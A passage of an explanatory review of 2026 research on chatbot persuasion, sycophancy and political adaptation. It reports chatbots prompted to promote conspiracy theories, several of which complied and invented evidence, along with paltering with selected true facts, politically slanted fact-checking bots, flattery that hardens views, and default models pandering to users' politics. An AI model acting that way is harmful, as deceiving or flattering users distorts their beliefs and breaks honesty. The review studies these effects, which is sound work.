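Even the 11.9-point effect of a chatbot that could invent evidence would raise the average across all statements by only 0.09 points if it affected just one of them. A trial of lying persuaders should therefore ask people about the specific falsehoods the chatbot told them, as well as about a fixed list of statements.

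A truth constraint still lets a chatbot mislead people in several ways. Even without the constraint, most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. Costello and colleagues compare its behaviour under the constraint to "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. Someone who checked each claim in the case for a Moon hoax would find no error in the remark about the missing stars. To catch the deception, they would have to ask whether the facts together supported the conclusion, and what the chatbot had left out.

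The truth constraint also can't remove falsehoods that the model fails to identify, which is presumably why some false claims remained. Its biggest limitation is that whoever writes the system prompt can delete it, so it can help an honest organisation avoid spreading falsehoods by accident but doesn't protect against a dishonest one.

### Refusal as a safeguard

A model that refuses to mislead people regardless of its system prompt would give better protection. In their fourth study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested four of the most advanced models of the time on 1,272 people. The models had their default safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the models were prompted to promote the theory.

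| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 seldom complied. It openly refused in only 15.6% of conversations, but argued against the theory in 62.5%. As a result, people assigned to talk to it believed the theory less afterward. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had complied almost every time. The other three models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, so newer models are not automatically safer.

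Among the models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the evidence that a chatbot can persuade without lying. It also means a company could reduce its model's false claims without making the model much less able to mislead.

GPT-5.2's refusals protect users from a developer who wants to deceive them, but the developer can switch to a different model. It is also unclear how far the refusals extend into ordinary politics. OpenAI's public rules let a developer instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, and the earlier GPT-5 argued persuasively about college tuition for illegal immigrants. A model might refuse to tell people that the government staged a terrorist attack but still give them a one-sided selection of facts about immigration.

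### Corrections and social media posts

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. People who had talked to a promoting chatbot read a notice that it might have used false information, then had a second conversation with a chatbot that rebutted its claims. In the study of standard GPT-4o without a truth constraint, this correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began with 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

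So the false beliefs were easy to correct, at least within the first few minutes, but the conditions were close to ideal. The second chatbot had the full transcript and the system prompt that had told the first one to deceive, so it could rebut the specific false claims. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a correction, or may hear one weeks later from a source they distrust. Because everyone received the correction immediately, the studies also can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

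In the fourth study, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clearly larger effect than promotion. It reduced the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points. Promotion by Claude and Grok increased sharing of supportive posts by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, which could have been due to chance, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect. In the conversations where the models complied, debunking still changed what people would post about three times as much as promotion did.

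This difference also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction, so it did not arise because debunking changed more minds. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe privately, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, nobody published these posts, and people may be more cautious in front of researchers than among friends who share their suspicions.

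If people seldom repeat what a lying chatbot tells them, it may mainly influence the people who talk to it. But voting is private, so a voter could act on a false belief without having to defend it in public.

### When few facts are available

The theories in these studies were often decades old, which helps a truthful debunker because other people have already collected the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on recent events, about which there was much less evidence. The first involved 472 people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second involved 1,042 people after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked to a chatbot prompted to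 reduce their belief, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject.

| Debunking conversation compared with | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation on an unrelated subject | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| List of known facts | −5.6 | −6.5 |

The figures are points on a 0 to 100 scale of belief in the theory each person had described. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the conversation, since reading the facts had little effect. When discussing the Trump shooting, the chatbot relied less on evidence and reasoning than chatbots had when debunking older theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew yet, asked people about their suspicions and advised them to rely on credible sources. After the Kirk assassination, about which more was known, its approach was closer to the one used for older theories.

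Some evidence suggests that people carried this caution over to later events. Two months after the first Trump experiment, police arrested a gunman near Trump. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to believe that the truth about that incident would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the same researchers asked people about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The debunking chatbot had no detectable effect on belief in conspiracies about that attack, although people who had talked to it scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

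The reductions of about 7 points were smaller than the 11 to 13 points for GPT-4o's debunking of older theories, though participants in the studies of older theories had started out unsure rather than suspicious. A chatbot that can invent evidence doesn't have to wait for facts to emerge, so its advantage over a truthful one might be greatest just after a crisis. This is a guess, because Costello, Rabb and colleagues did not test a chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories.

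### Fact-checkers with a political side

People can also acquire false beliefs from a chatbot that they ask to check the news. Social media companies have moved away from human fact-checkers and built chatbots such as Grok into their platforms, and a developer can give such a chatbot a political leaning. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots with a political leaning on 705 Americans. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a system prompt with a left-wing or right-wing outlook and limited its web searches mainly to news outlets on that side. But they also told it to cite independent fact-checking sites where possible, which probably helped keep its answers accurate.

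Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines, four true and four false, on a scale from 1 to 5. After asking a chatbot about each headline, they rated the headline again. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, people chose one chatbot for all eight, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives chose the one on their own side. The table shows the average change in trust.

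| Headline and chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, verdict "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, verdict "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, verdict "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, verdict "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. People lost about as much trust in false headlines whether or not they saw the chatbot as sharing their politics. In the first experiment, true headlines that favoured the other side gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side, but headlines that suited the user's own politics gained about as much trust whichever side the chatbot seemed to be on. Most participants could tell which way the chatbots leaned, so the weak effect was not simply due to the prompts failing to make those leanings apparent.

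Mistakes made a much bigger difference. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Using the figures from the first experiment, and assuming that every verdict is either "true" or "false", we can work out how often the chatbot has to be right about true headlines to avoid lowering trust in them overall. If it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the break-even point is where

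0.93*p* = 0.96(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.51. Both chatbots did far better than this. The left-wing one was right about 88% to 91% of the true headlines, and the right-wing one about 80% to 86%. But a developer who wanted to discredit accurate reporting could instruct the chatbot to call it false, and these results suggest that many users would go along. They can't show this directly, because He and colleagues did not assign wrong verdicts at random. The chatbot probably made most of its mistakes on confusing headlines, about which people may have been easier to sway.

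For *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but hardly anyone did when the AI was available. People with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people rely on the AI less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

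None of this required a persuasive prompt, so a default chatbot can mislead people too, which matters when it serves as the comparison for a persuasive one. The comparison is probably sound on established subjects, since doing research with a default chatbot left people in the British trial better informed. It may be less sound for recent news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. A trial of persuasive prompts that used claims like these might find little difference between the persuasive and default chatbots because both were spreading the same falsehoods.

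## What an instruction to flatter changes

A sycophantic chatbot can agree with the user, praise the user, or select facts that support what the user already thinks. Suppose Ruth, the climate doubter, tells a chatbot that wind farms are a waste of money. Each of these invented replies shows only one of the three behaviors.

| Part | Reply to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Agreement | "Yes, I think you're right about wind farms." |
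| Praise | "You've clearly thought about this more carefully than most people." |
| Selected facts | "When the grid can't carry all their power, wind farms get paid to switch off." |

The praise might make Ruth surer of her judgement, but it gives her no new reason to think wind farms are wasteful.

A chatbot's agreement is evidence that a user is right only if the chatbot is less likely to agree when the user is wrong. Suppose Ruth is 50% sure of a claim, and thinks the chatbot is an honest adviser that agrees with people 80% of the time when they are right and 20% when they are wrong. Its agreement should multiply her odds by 80/20 = 4, which makes her 80% sure. If she knows that it agrees with everybody, its agreement shouldn't change her odds.

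The selected fact is true in Britain, and Ruth could keep it in mind even if she ignored the chatbot's opinion. But she can't see what the chatbot left out, such as how much electricity the wind farms produce the rest of the time. Selected facts therefore seem the most likely of the three to change what she believes.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of content and tone separately in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants used an AI search tool that gave them information for or against ranked-choice voting, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes. The sycophantic tone had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own.

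The information took a side regardless of what the participant thought, so that part of the experiment tested persuasion more than sycophancy. Many people also know little about ranked-choice voting, and both effects were weaker among participants who had come across it before. A sycophantic tone may therefore have less effect on views about climate change or immigration, which the British trial covered. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slanted information. This is hard to reconcile with the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more.

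### Thirty decisions, with and without a sycophantic prompt

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a sycophantic prompt on a much wider range of topics. (Figures here are from the version of 6 October 2026.) In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, chosen at random from 30 that another team had assembled. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing savings between a bank account and the stock market, and estimating a tax bill. Most tasks paid real money that depended on the participant's choice.

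For each task, people said which way they were leaning. They then either made their decision right away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The default chatbot's system prompt contained instructions to have a friendly conversation about the decision and keep replies short. The sycophantic prompt added one sentence, an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Everyone made some decisions with each version and some with no chat. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included the person's leaning, and only about one person in seven edited that message.

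The researchers checked whether the prompt changed what the chatbot said, which the British trial did not do. They listed 201 arguments that might come up across the tasks, and an AI rater recorded which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The extra sentence in the prompt increased this gap to 59 points.

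Conlon and Schwardmann examined how this affected people's choices by comparing those who had leaned in opposite directions on the same task. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap between the two groups should grow.

| | No chat | Default chatbot | Sycophantic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
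| Change in the gap compared with no chat | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for that change | – | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

In a task where choices had a standard deviation of one dollar, the two groups would end up $1.03 apart without a chat, 81 cents apart after talking to the default chatbot, and about a dollar apart after talking to the sycophantic one. So the default chatbot narrowed the gap, even though most of its arguments supported what people already thought. The sycophantic prompt removed most of that effect, but did not leave the groups further apart than they would have been without a chat.

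Most experts did not expect this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot similar to ChatGPT would widen the gap.

The interpretation of this result also depends on the comparison group. If the experiment had included only the two chatbots, it would have shown that the sycophantic prompt left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which might have been reported as evidence that flattery polarises. Comparison with the group that had no chat shows that the prompt mostly cancelled a benefit of talking to the other chatbot.

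The sycophantic prompt affected people's confidence more than their choices. Participants said how sure they were that the best decision lay on the side they had leaned towards. Compared with no chat, the sycophantic prompt widened the gap between opposite-leaning groups on this measure by 0.12 standard deviations, while the default chatbot narrowed it slightly, if at all. Someone who leaned towards giving the stranger very little gave about as much as they would have without a chat, but felt surer that this was right.

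The default chatbot probably drew people together by giving them information. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to it made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Across all tasks, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together when the chatbot had mentioned more facts. A chatbot that gives three arguments for a decision and two against can still give someone more arguments than they would have thought of alone.

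Conlon and Schwardmann also measured all three parts of sycophancy in each conversation. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, followed by agreement and then praise. This matches the ranked-choice voting experiment, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not vary the three parts separately. A person who argues firmly for one option may get more supporting arguments from the chatbot and also be less likely to change their mind.

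### Newer models, political tasks and products on the market

Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned half of the conversations to GPT-4o and half to GPT-5.2. With the sycophantic prompt, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations, while GPT-5.2 widened it by 0.05. The widening could easily have been due to chance, but the difference between the models was probably real. The British trial used only GPT-4o, which may have kept giving people useful information there too, despite the instruction to flatter them. That would help explain why they learned about as much as they did with the default version. A newer model might follow such an instruction more fully.

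Few of the 30 tasks were political. In one, people said how much they supported a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The default chatbot had no clear polarising effect on their answers. It came close to polarising people in only one task, which was about how much they would pay for coffee.

Conlon and Schwardmann group the policy task with seven others that involve moral or social concerns, such as how much society should spend on curing a disease. In this group, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval for the change, −0.21 to 0.07) and the sycophantic prompt widened it by 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22). Neither change is distinguishable from zero, and the effects did not differ reliably from those in the other tasks. But the interval for the sycophantic prompt is wide enough to include a moderate polarising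 effect. The researchers acknowledge that flattery may have a larger effect on subjects tied to people's identity, and point to the experiment by Rathje and colleagues on divisive political issues.

The payments could matter too. People who stand to lose money by choosing badly have a financial reason to listen to arguments against their first idea, which they don't have when forming an opinion about immigration.

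To check whether their chatbots resembled real products, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the one prompted to flatter. The models showed no trend towards more sycophancy after 2024. The experiment therefore tested more flattery than people currently get from models without such an instruction. Participants didn't seem to want more flattery, since they rated the sycophantic version as slightly less useful and enjoyable.

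### How users could correct for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model in which users expect some flattery and subtract it.

Ruth, who has doubts about climate change, guesses that green levies make up 20% of a household energy bill. Colin, who doesn't share her doubts, guesses 8%. The chatbot estimates 12%, but it shifts its answer to each user towards what they already think. Both users expect a shift of 3 points, so they adjust the answer by 3 points in the opposite direction. Each then settles halfway between the corrected answer and their first guess.

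| Actual shift | Ruth hears | Colin hears | Ruth infers | Colin infers | Final guesses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | – | – | 20% and 8% | 12 |
| 3 points, as expected | 15% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 16% and 10% | 6 |
| 6 points | 18% | 6% | 15% | 9% | 17.5% and 8.5% | 9 |
| 9 points | 21% | 3% | 18% | 6% | 19% and 7% | 12 |

When the chatbot flatters them as much as they expect, both recover its honest estimate and move closer together. Flattery causes trouble only when there is more of it than they expected:

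error in what the user infers = actual shift − expected shift

In the last row, the unexpected flattery exactly cancels the benefit of the information. Similarly, in the experiment, the default chatbot drew people together, while the more sycophantic one left them about as far apart as before. If the chatbot shifted its answers even more, Ruth and Colin would end up further apart than they started.

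The model also predicts that people who underestimate flattery will benefit less. If Ruth and Colin expected no shift and got 3 points, they would finish 9 points apart instead of 6. In the experiment, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.07 among the rest. Perhaps regular users had learned how much chatbots flatter. But regular use wasn't randomly assigned, so these users may just have been better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

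### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

Batista and Griffiths reach a more pessimistic conclusion because the users in their proof do not expect flattery. Their guessing game about the numbers 2, 4, 6 shows how badly flattery can mislead such users.

Imagine that only even numbers up to 20 are allowed. A player guesses that the numbers must go up by two, though in fact any three even numbers would do. The chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12. Only 8 sequences in this range go up by two, while there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of even numbers in total. If the chatbot picked its examples at random from those that fit the rule, this one would have a probability of 1/8 under the player's rule and 1/1,000 under the true one. The player should therefore multiply the odds on the guess by

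(1/8) / (1/1,000) = 125

But if the chatbot picks examples to match the guess, it will choose from the same 8 sequences whichever rule is true. The probability is then 1/8 under either rule, so the odds should be multiplied by 1 and the player has learned nothing. The chatbot's example was valid in both cases, which differ only in how the player assumes the chatbot chose it.

The experiment had five versions of the chatbot, two of which help to separate the parts of sycophancy.

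| Instruction to the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Give random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise and validate the player | 11.8% | not given |
| Give examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players whom the chatbot praised did no worse than those with the default version. Each group had only about 100 people, so the difference between 11.8% and 5.9% may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that praise added to the harm already done by the default chatbot's choice of examples. This again suggests that the choice of examples matters more than praise.

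Confidence fell steeply among people shown random examples because the examples often broke the rule they had guessed. But about 16% of this group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which weakens the comparison. Batista and Griffiths also warn that the game is abstract and has low stakes. Political beliefs may be harder to shift, or flattery may be stronger on political subjects because companies train models to avoid giving offence.

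*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a long conversation between a chatbot and a user who is trying to decide whether a claim is true. In the simulation, it is. In each round the user voices an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, so each one she hears should multiply or divide her odds that the claim is true by 60/40 = 1.5.

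Suppose she voices the false view. An impartial chatbot would pick a piece of evidence at random, and it would support her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that is not allowed to lie can still support her unless both pieces point towards the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So it supports her false view

1 − 0.36 = 64% of the time

Her belief tends to drift towards the truth with the impartial chatbot and away from it with the sycophant. As she drifts away from the truth, she voices the false view more often, and the sycophant gives her more support for it. Once she has heard twelve more facts for the false view than against it, her odds of believing it have grown by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, and she is more than 99% sure of it. If she had voiced the true view early on, the same chatbot would have sped her towards the truth. Some simulated users therefore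 became certain of the truth and others of the opposite, although all started undecided and reasoned perfectly.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. They also simulated users who suspected flattery and tried to work out from the replies how much the chatbot was flattering them.

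| | User assumes an impartial chatbot | User suspects flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | risk rises steadily, to half of all users if it always flatters | risk is lower, and clearly raised only when it flatters in 10% to 50% of replies |
| Chatbot may use only true facts | risk is lower, but clearly raised when it flatters in just 10% of replies | risk is lower again, but clearly raised when it flatters in 20% of replies or more |

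A suspicious user soon notices constant flattery from a chatbot and stops learning from it, but occasional flattery is harder to spot. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled suspicious users more often than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to detect from the conversation. Restricting a chatbot to true facts helps against flattery, as it did against persuasion, but doesn't remove the danger.

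A perfect reasoner who knows about the flattery can still go wrong. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60. Her beliefs are right on average, but the prosecutor's choice of test has still raised many cases to her threshold for conviction.

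### Which assumption separates the models

The models differ mainly in what users assume when they read a chatbot's reply. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, experienced users know roughly how much the chatbot flatters people and correct for it. Users in Batista and Griffiths' proof and in the simplest simulation by Chandra and colleagues assume that the chatbot doesn't flatter them at all. The suspicious users in the later simulations know that flattery is possible but have to estimate the amount.

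The evidence on what real people assume is mixed. Regular AI users got more out of the default chatbot in the 30 tasks, as we would expect if they corrected for flattery. Yet players in the number game became more confident when a chatbot gave them matching examples, which they shouldn't have done if they had seen through it. People may find it easier to discount an adviser's arguments than its examples, because they expect an adviser to have an opinion, while a sequence like 8, 10, 12 looks like plain data. A list of true facts about immigration could look like plain data too. Suspicion isn't always enough to protect people, either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions kept getting worse even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

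An experiment could test this directly by telling half of the participants what is in the system prompt. If users normally correct for flattery as well as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, this information should make little difference with a default chatbot and help more with a sycophantic one.

The studies also measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from a chatbot with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared a chatbot with an unbiased source of examples. A default chatbot could easily be better than no advice and worse than an unbiased source. In the 30 tasks, people had short conversations and the researchers measured the average effect. Chandra and colleagues simulated long conversations and counted the worst outcomes. If a chatbot brought 99 users slightly closer to the truth and convinced one that he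 was living in a simulation, the average would still look good.

### How default chatbots already adapt to a user's politics

These experiments use the default chatbot as the less flattering option, but it may already adapt its political answers to the user. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the user in conversations with ChatGPT-4o and Grok. DeepSeek took on five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. It never named its ideology. The researchers ran each combination of identity and tone 100 times.

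According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This figure calls for caution because the simulated users were told to win the argument and, by one of the study's measures, judged their own success. A chatbot that gives way to a good argument isn't necessarily flattering the user. But the simulated users often held positions that contradicted one another, so the chatbots can't have been right to agree with all of them.

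After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" in over 85% of cases after talking to a centrist or liberal user, but in about 60% to 70% after talking to one from the populist right. Otherwise it typically hedged, for example by mentioning people's concerns before explaining that investigations had found no evidence.

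ChatGPT hardly adapted its answers on other facts. It rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good in practically every case, and its explanation of global warming did not vary with the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers where the wording of a question leaves room to hedge, but not where hedging would amount to obvious misinformation. This could be another reason why the British trial found so little. Its questionnaire tested beliefs about specific facts, and GPT-4o may still give accurate answers about many of those when it flatters people in other ways. However, the chatbots in the audit were not instructed to flatter, so the audit can't show how consistently they would have given accurate answers with such an instruction.

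Both chatbots also recommended different news sources to conservative and liberal users. The most left-wing user received 98% of Grok's recommendations for books by the left-wing author Naomi Klein. ChatGPT suggested health-food and vegan restaurants to that user about three times as often as to any other. Such recommendations also affect which facts users see outside the conversation. If Ruth asks where to read more about wind farms, she may find a one-sided set of facts in the suggested articles even if the chatbot's own answer was balanced.

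Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. To see whether the same thing happens with real users, they analysed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 for entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". For each additional point in the user's score, ChatGPT's score was 0.32 points higher. The relationship was about as strong when they compared only conversations on the same topic, and stronger, at 0.42, when they compared different conversations by the same person.

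Copying someone's vocabulary is a mild form of agreement, and a chatbot might do it just to stay on the subject. Neither the audit nor the WildChat analysis measured what people believed afterwards, but both show that two people can get different political answers from a default chatbot even when no one has written a sycophantic prompt.

Researchers who test a model's politics can run into the same problem. Standard questionnaires usually place leading models on the political left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three such tests to six models and found that the answers depended partly on who the models inferred was asking. A model that gives left-wing answers to a university researcher might therefore answer Ruth differently.

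## Extreme views, certainty and radical positions

A chatbot that agrees with Ruth about wind farms might make her oppose them more strongly, or only make her more certain of her existing view. It might also widen the gap between her views and Colin's, or lead her to think that sabotaging a wind farm would be justified. Each of these effects can happen without the others, though people sometimes call them all "extremism".

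### How the four differ

Polarisation is the gap between people or groups on opposing sides, whereas extremity is an answer's distance from the midpoint. The table shows three ways two people's answers might change.

| What happens | First person | Second person | Average distance from midpoint | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters become keener | 5 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1 → 1 |
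| One of two supporters changes sides | 5 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
| Two opponents harden | 2 → 1 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 6 |

Extremity rises without polarisation in the first row, and polarisation rises without extremity in the second. Only in the third do they rise together.

Researchers need to ask about certainty separately. Ruth could stay at 2 while her certainty rises from 60 to 90 out of 100. Colin could be completely certain of a 4 because he has thought hard about the subject and favours a compromise.

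Whether a position is radical depends on the content of the statement. Someone who answers 7 to "net zero should be a priority" is at the extreme of the scale, but many ordinary politicians would give the same answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how far political violence is justified, a person who goes from 0 to 20 has become more radical but has also moved 20 points closer to the midpoint, so a measure of extremity would record the change as moderation.

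### What the British trial counted

Luettgau and colleagues measured extremism from the political opinions participants rated before and after doing their research. They counted a change only when an answer crossed the centre of the scale, which they put at 3.5. The table compares the results of this rule with the change in distance from 4 for some possible answers.

| Before → after | Change in extremity | Counted in the British trial? |
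|---|---|---|
| 5 → 7 | +2 | no |
| 2 → 1 | +1 | no |
| 4 → 5 | +1 | no |
| 4 → 3 | +1 | yes |
| 3 → 5 | 0 | yes |
| 7 → 3 | −2 | yes |

In effect, the researchers counted people who switched sides. They missed people whose views hardened, and included people who went from a strong opinion to a mild one on the other side.

The centre of 3.5 is also odd because the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. A neutral answer therefore counts as agreement, so moving from neutral to mild disagreement crosses the line but moving from neutral to mild agreement does not. (If the team had stored the answers as 0 to 6, the middle would be 3 and a neutral answer would count as disagreement.) Someone with no firm opinion might also answer 3 one time and 4 the next, which would count as a change even though they had learned nothing.

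This measure could even make flattery appear to have the opposite of its real effect. A successful sycophant keeps people on the side they started on, so fewer would cross to the other side even as their views hardened. If a persuader moved Ruth from 2 to 5, that would count as a crossing, although she would end up closer to the middle.

For chatbots against search, the estimate was 0.004, with a 95% credible interval from −0.13 to 0.13. That looks like a precise null result, but the coefficient answers a narrow question. It compares progressive statements with conservative ones, and asks whether the difference between them depended on the tool:

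(extra crossings from research on progressive statements − extra crossings on conservative ones, with a chatbot) − (the same difference, with search)

If, for both kinds of statement, 10% of searchers' answers and 20% of chatbot users' answers switched sides after research, chatbots would have doubled the rate of switching, but the coefficient would still be zero.

This result is likely because the questionnaire pairs each opinion with its opposite. Someone who comes to support net zero should cross the line on both the statement for it and the one against it, so crossings should be about equally common for progressive and conservative statements whichever tool people use. Luettgau and colleagues don't report how much the choice of tool affected crossings overall, which would be more useful.

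The paper gives no figure for extremism with the prompted chatbots. It describes that trial's estimates as similar to the earlier ones, but the only one it reports is for political knowledge. The claim that persuasive and sycophantic prompts left people no more extreme therefore rests on a general remark about a measure that would not have detected the problem.

The team could fix this without recruiting anybody, since it has each person's ratings from before and after. For each opinion it could calculate

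change in extremity = |after − 4| − |before − 4|

and compare the average across the three versions of GPT-4o. It could not do the same for certainty, because the questionnaire didn't ask how sure people were.

### Flattery and gun control

Rathje and colleagues examined this question in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes how the experiments differed.

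| Experiment | People | Models | Chatbots that discussed politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | flattering, disagreeing, default |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | flattering, disagreeing, default |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | flattering and disagreeing, each with and without facts |

In the first experiment, Americans had a short conversation with a chatbot about gun control. The researchers instructed the flattering chatbot to validate and affirm the person's view, and the disagreeing chatbot to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

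Iyer found that the flattering chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 compared with the control group. If these points are percentages of the scale's full length, 2.68 would be about 0.16 on a seven-point scale, roughly equivalent to one person in six moving one step outwards. This effect is small, but it came from one brief conversation. Certainty rose more than extremity did. Similarly, people in Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks became surer of their leanings but did not act on them more strongly than if they had not chatted.

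Rathje and colleagues had expected the default chatbot to make people more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. It may still have had a smaller effect that the experiment could not detect, so the instruction to flatter may not account for the whole 2.68 points.

The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Rathje and colleagues describe the same pattern across their experiments as a whole, with flattering chatbots making people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing chatbots making them less so.

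The third experiment separated the facts a flattering chatbot selects from the validation it offers. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge people's views, while others only validated those views or disagreed with them. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the flattering version ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no difference in extremity. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided facts made people's views more extreme. This agrees with the evidence from ranked-choice voting and the number game that selected information matters more than praise.

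However, this comparison is between flattering and disagreeing chatbots, so it can't show by itself which of them moved people. In the first experiment the two were 4.96 points apart (2.68 + 2.28), and nearly half of that came from the disagreeing chatbot. Perhaps facts mainly help a chatbot moderate the views of users it disagrees with, and do less to harden the views of users it agrees with. Each version in the third experiment also had only a few hundred users, so a small effect of validation alone could have gone undetected.

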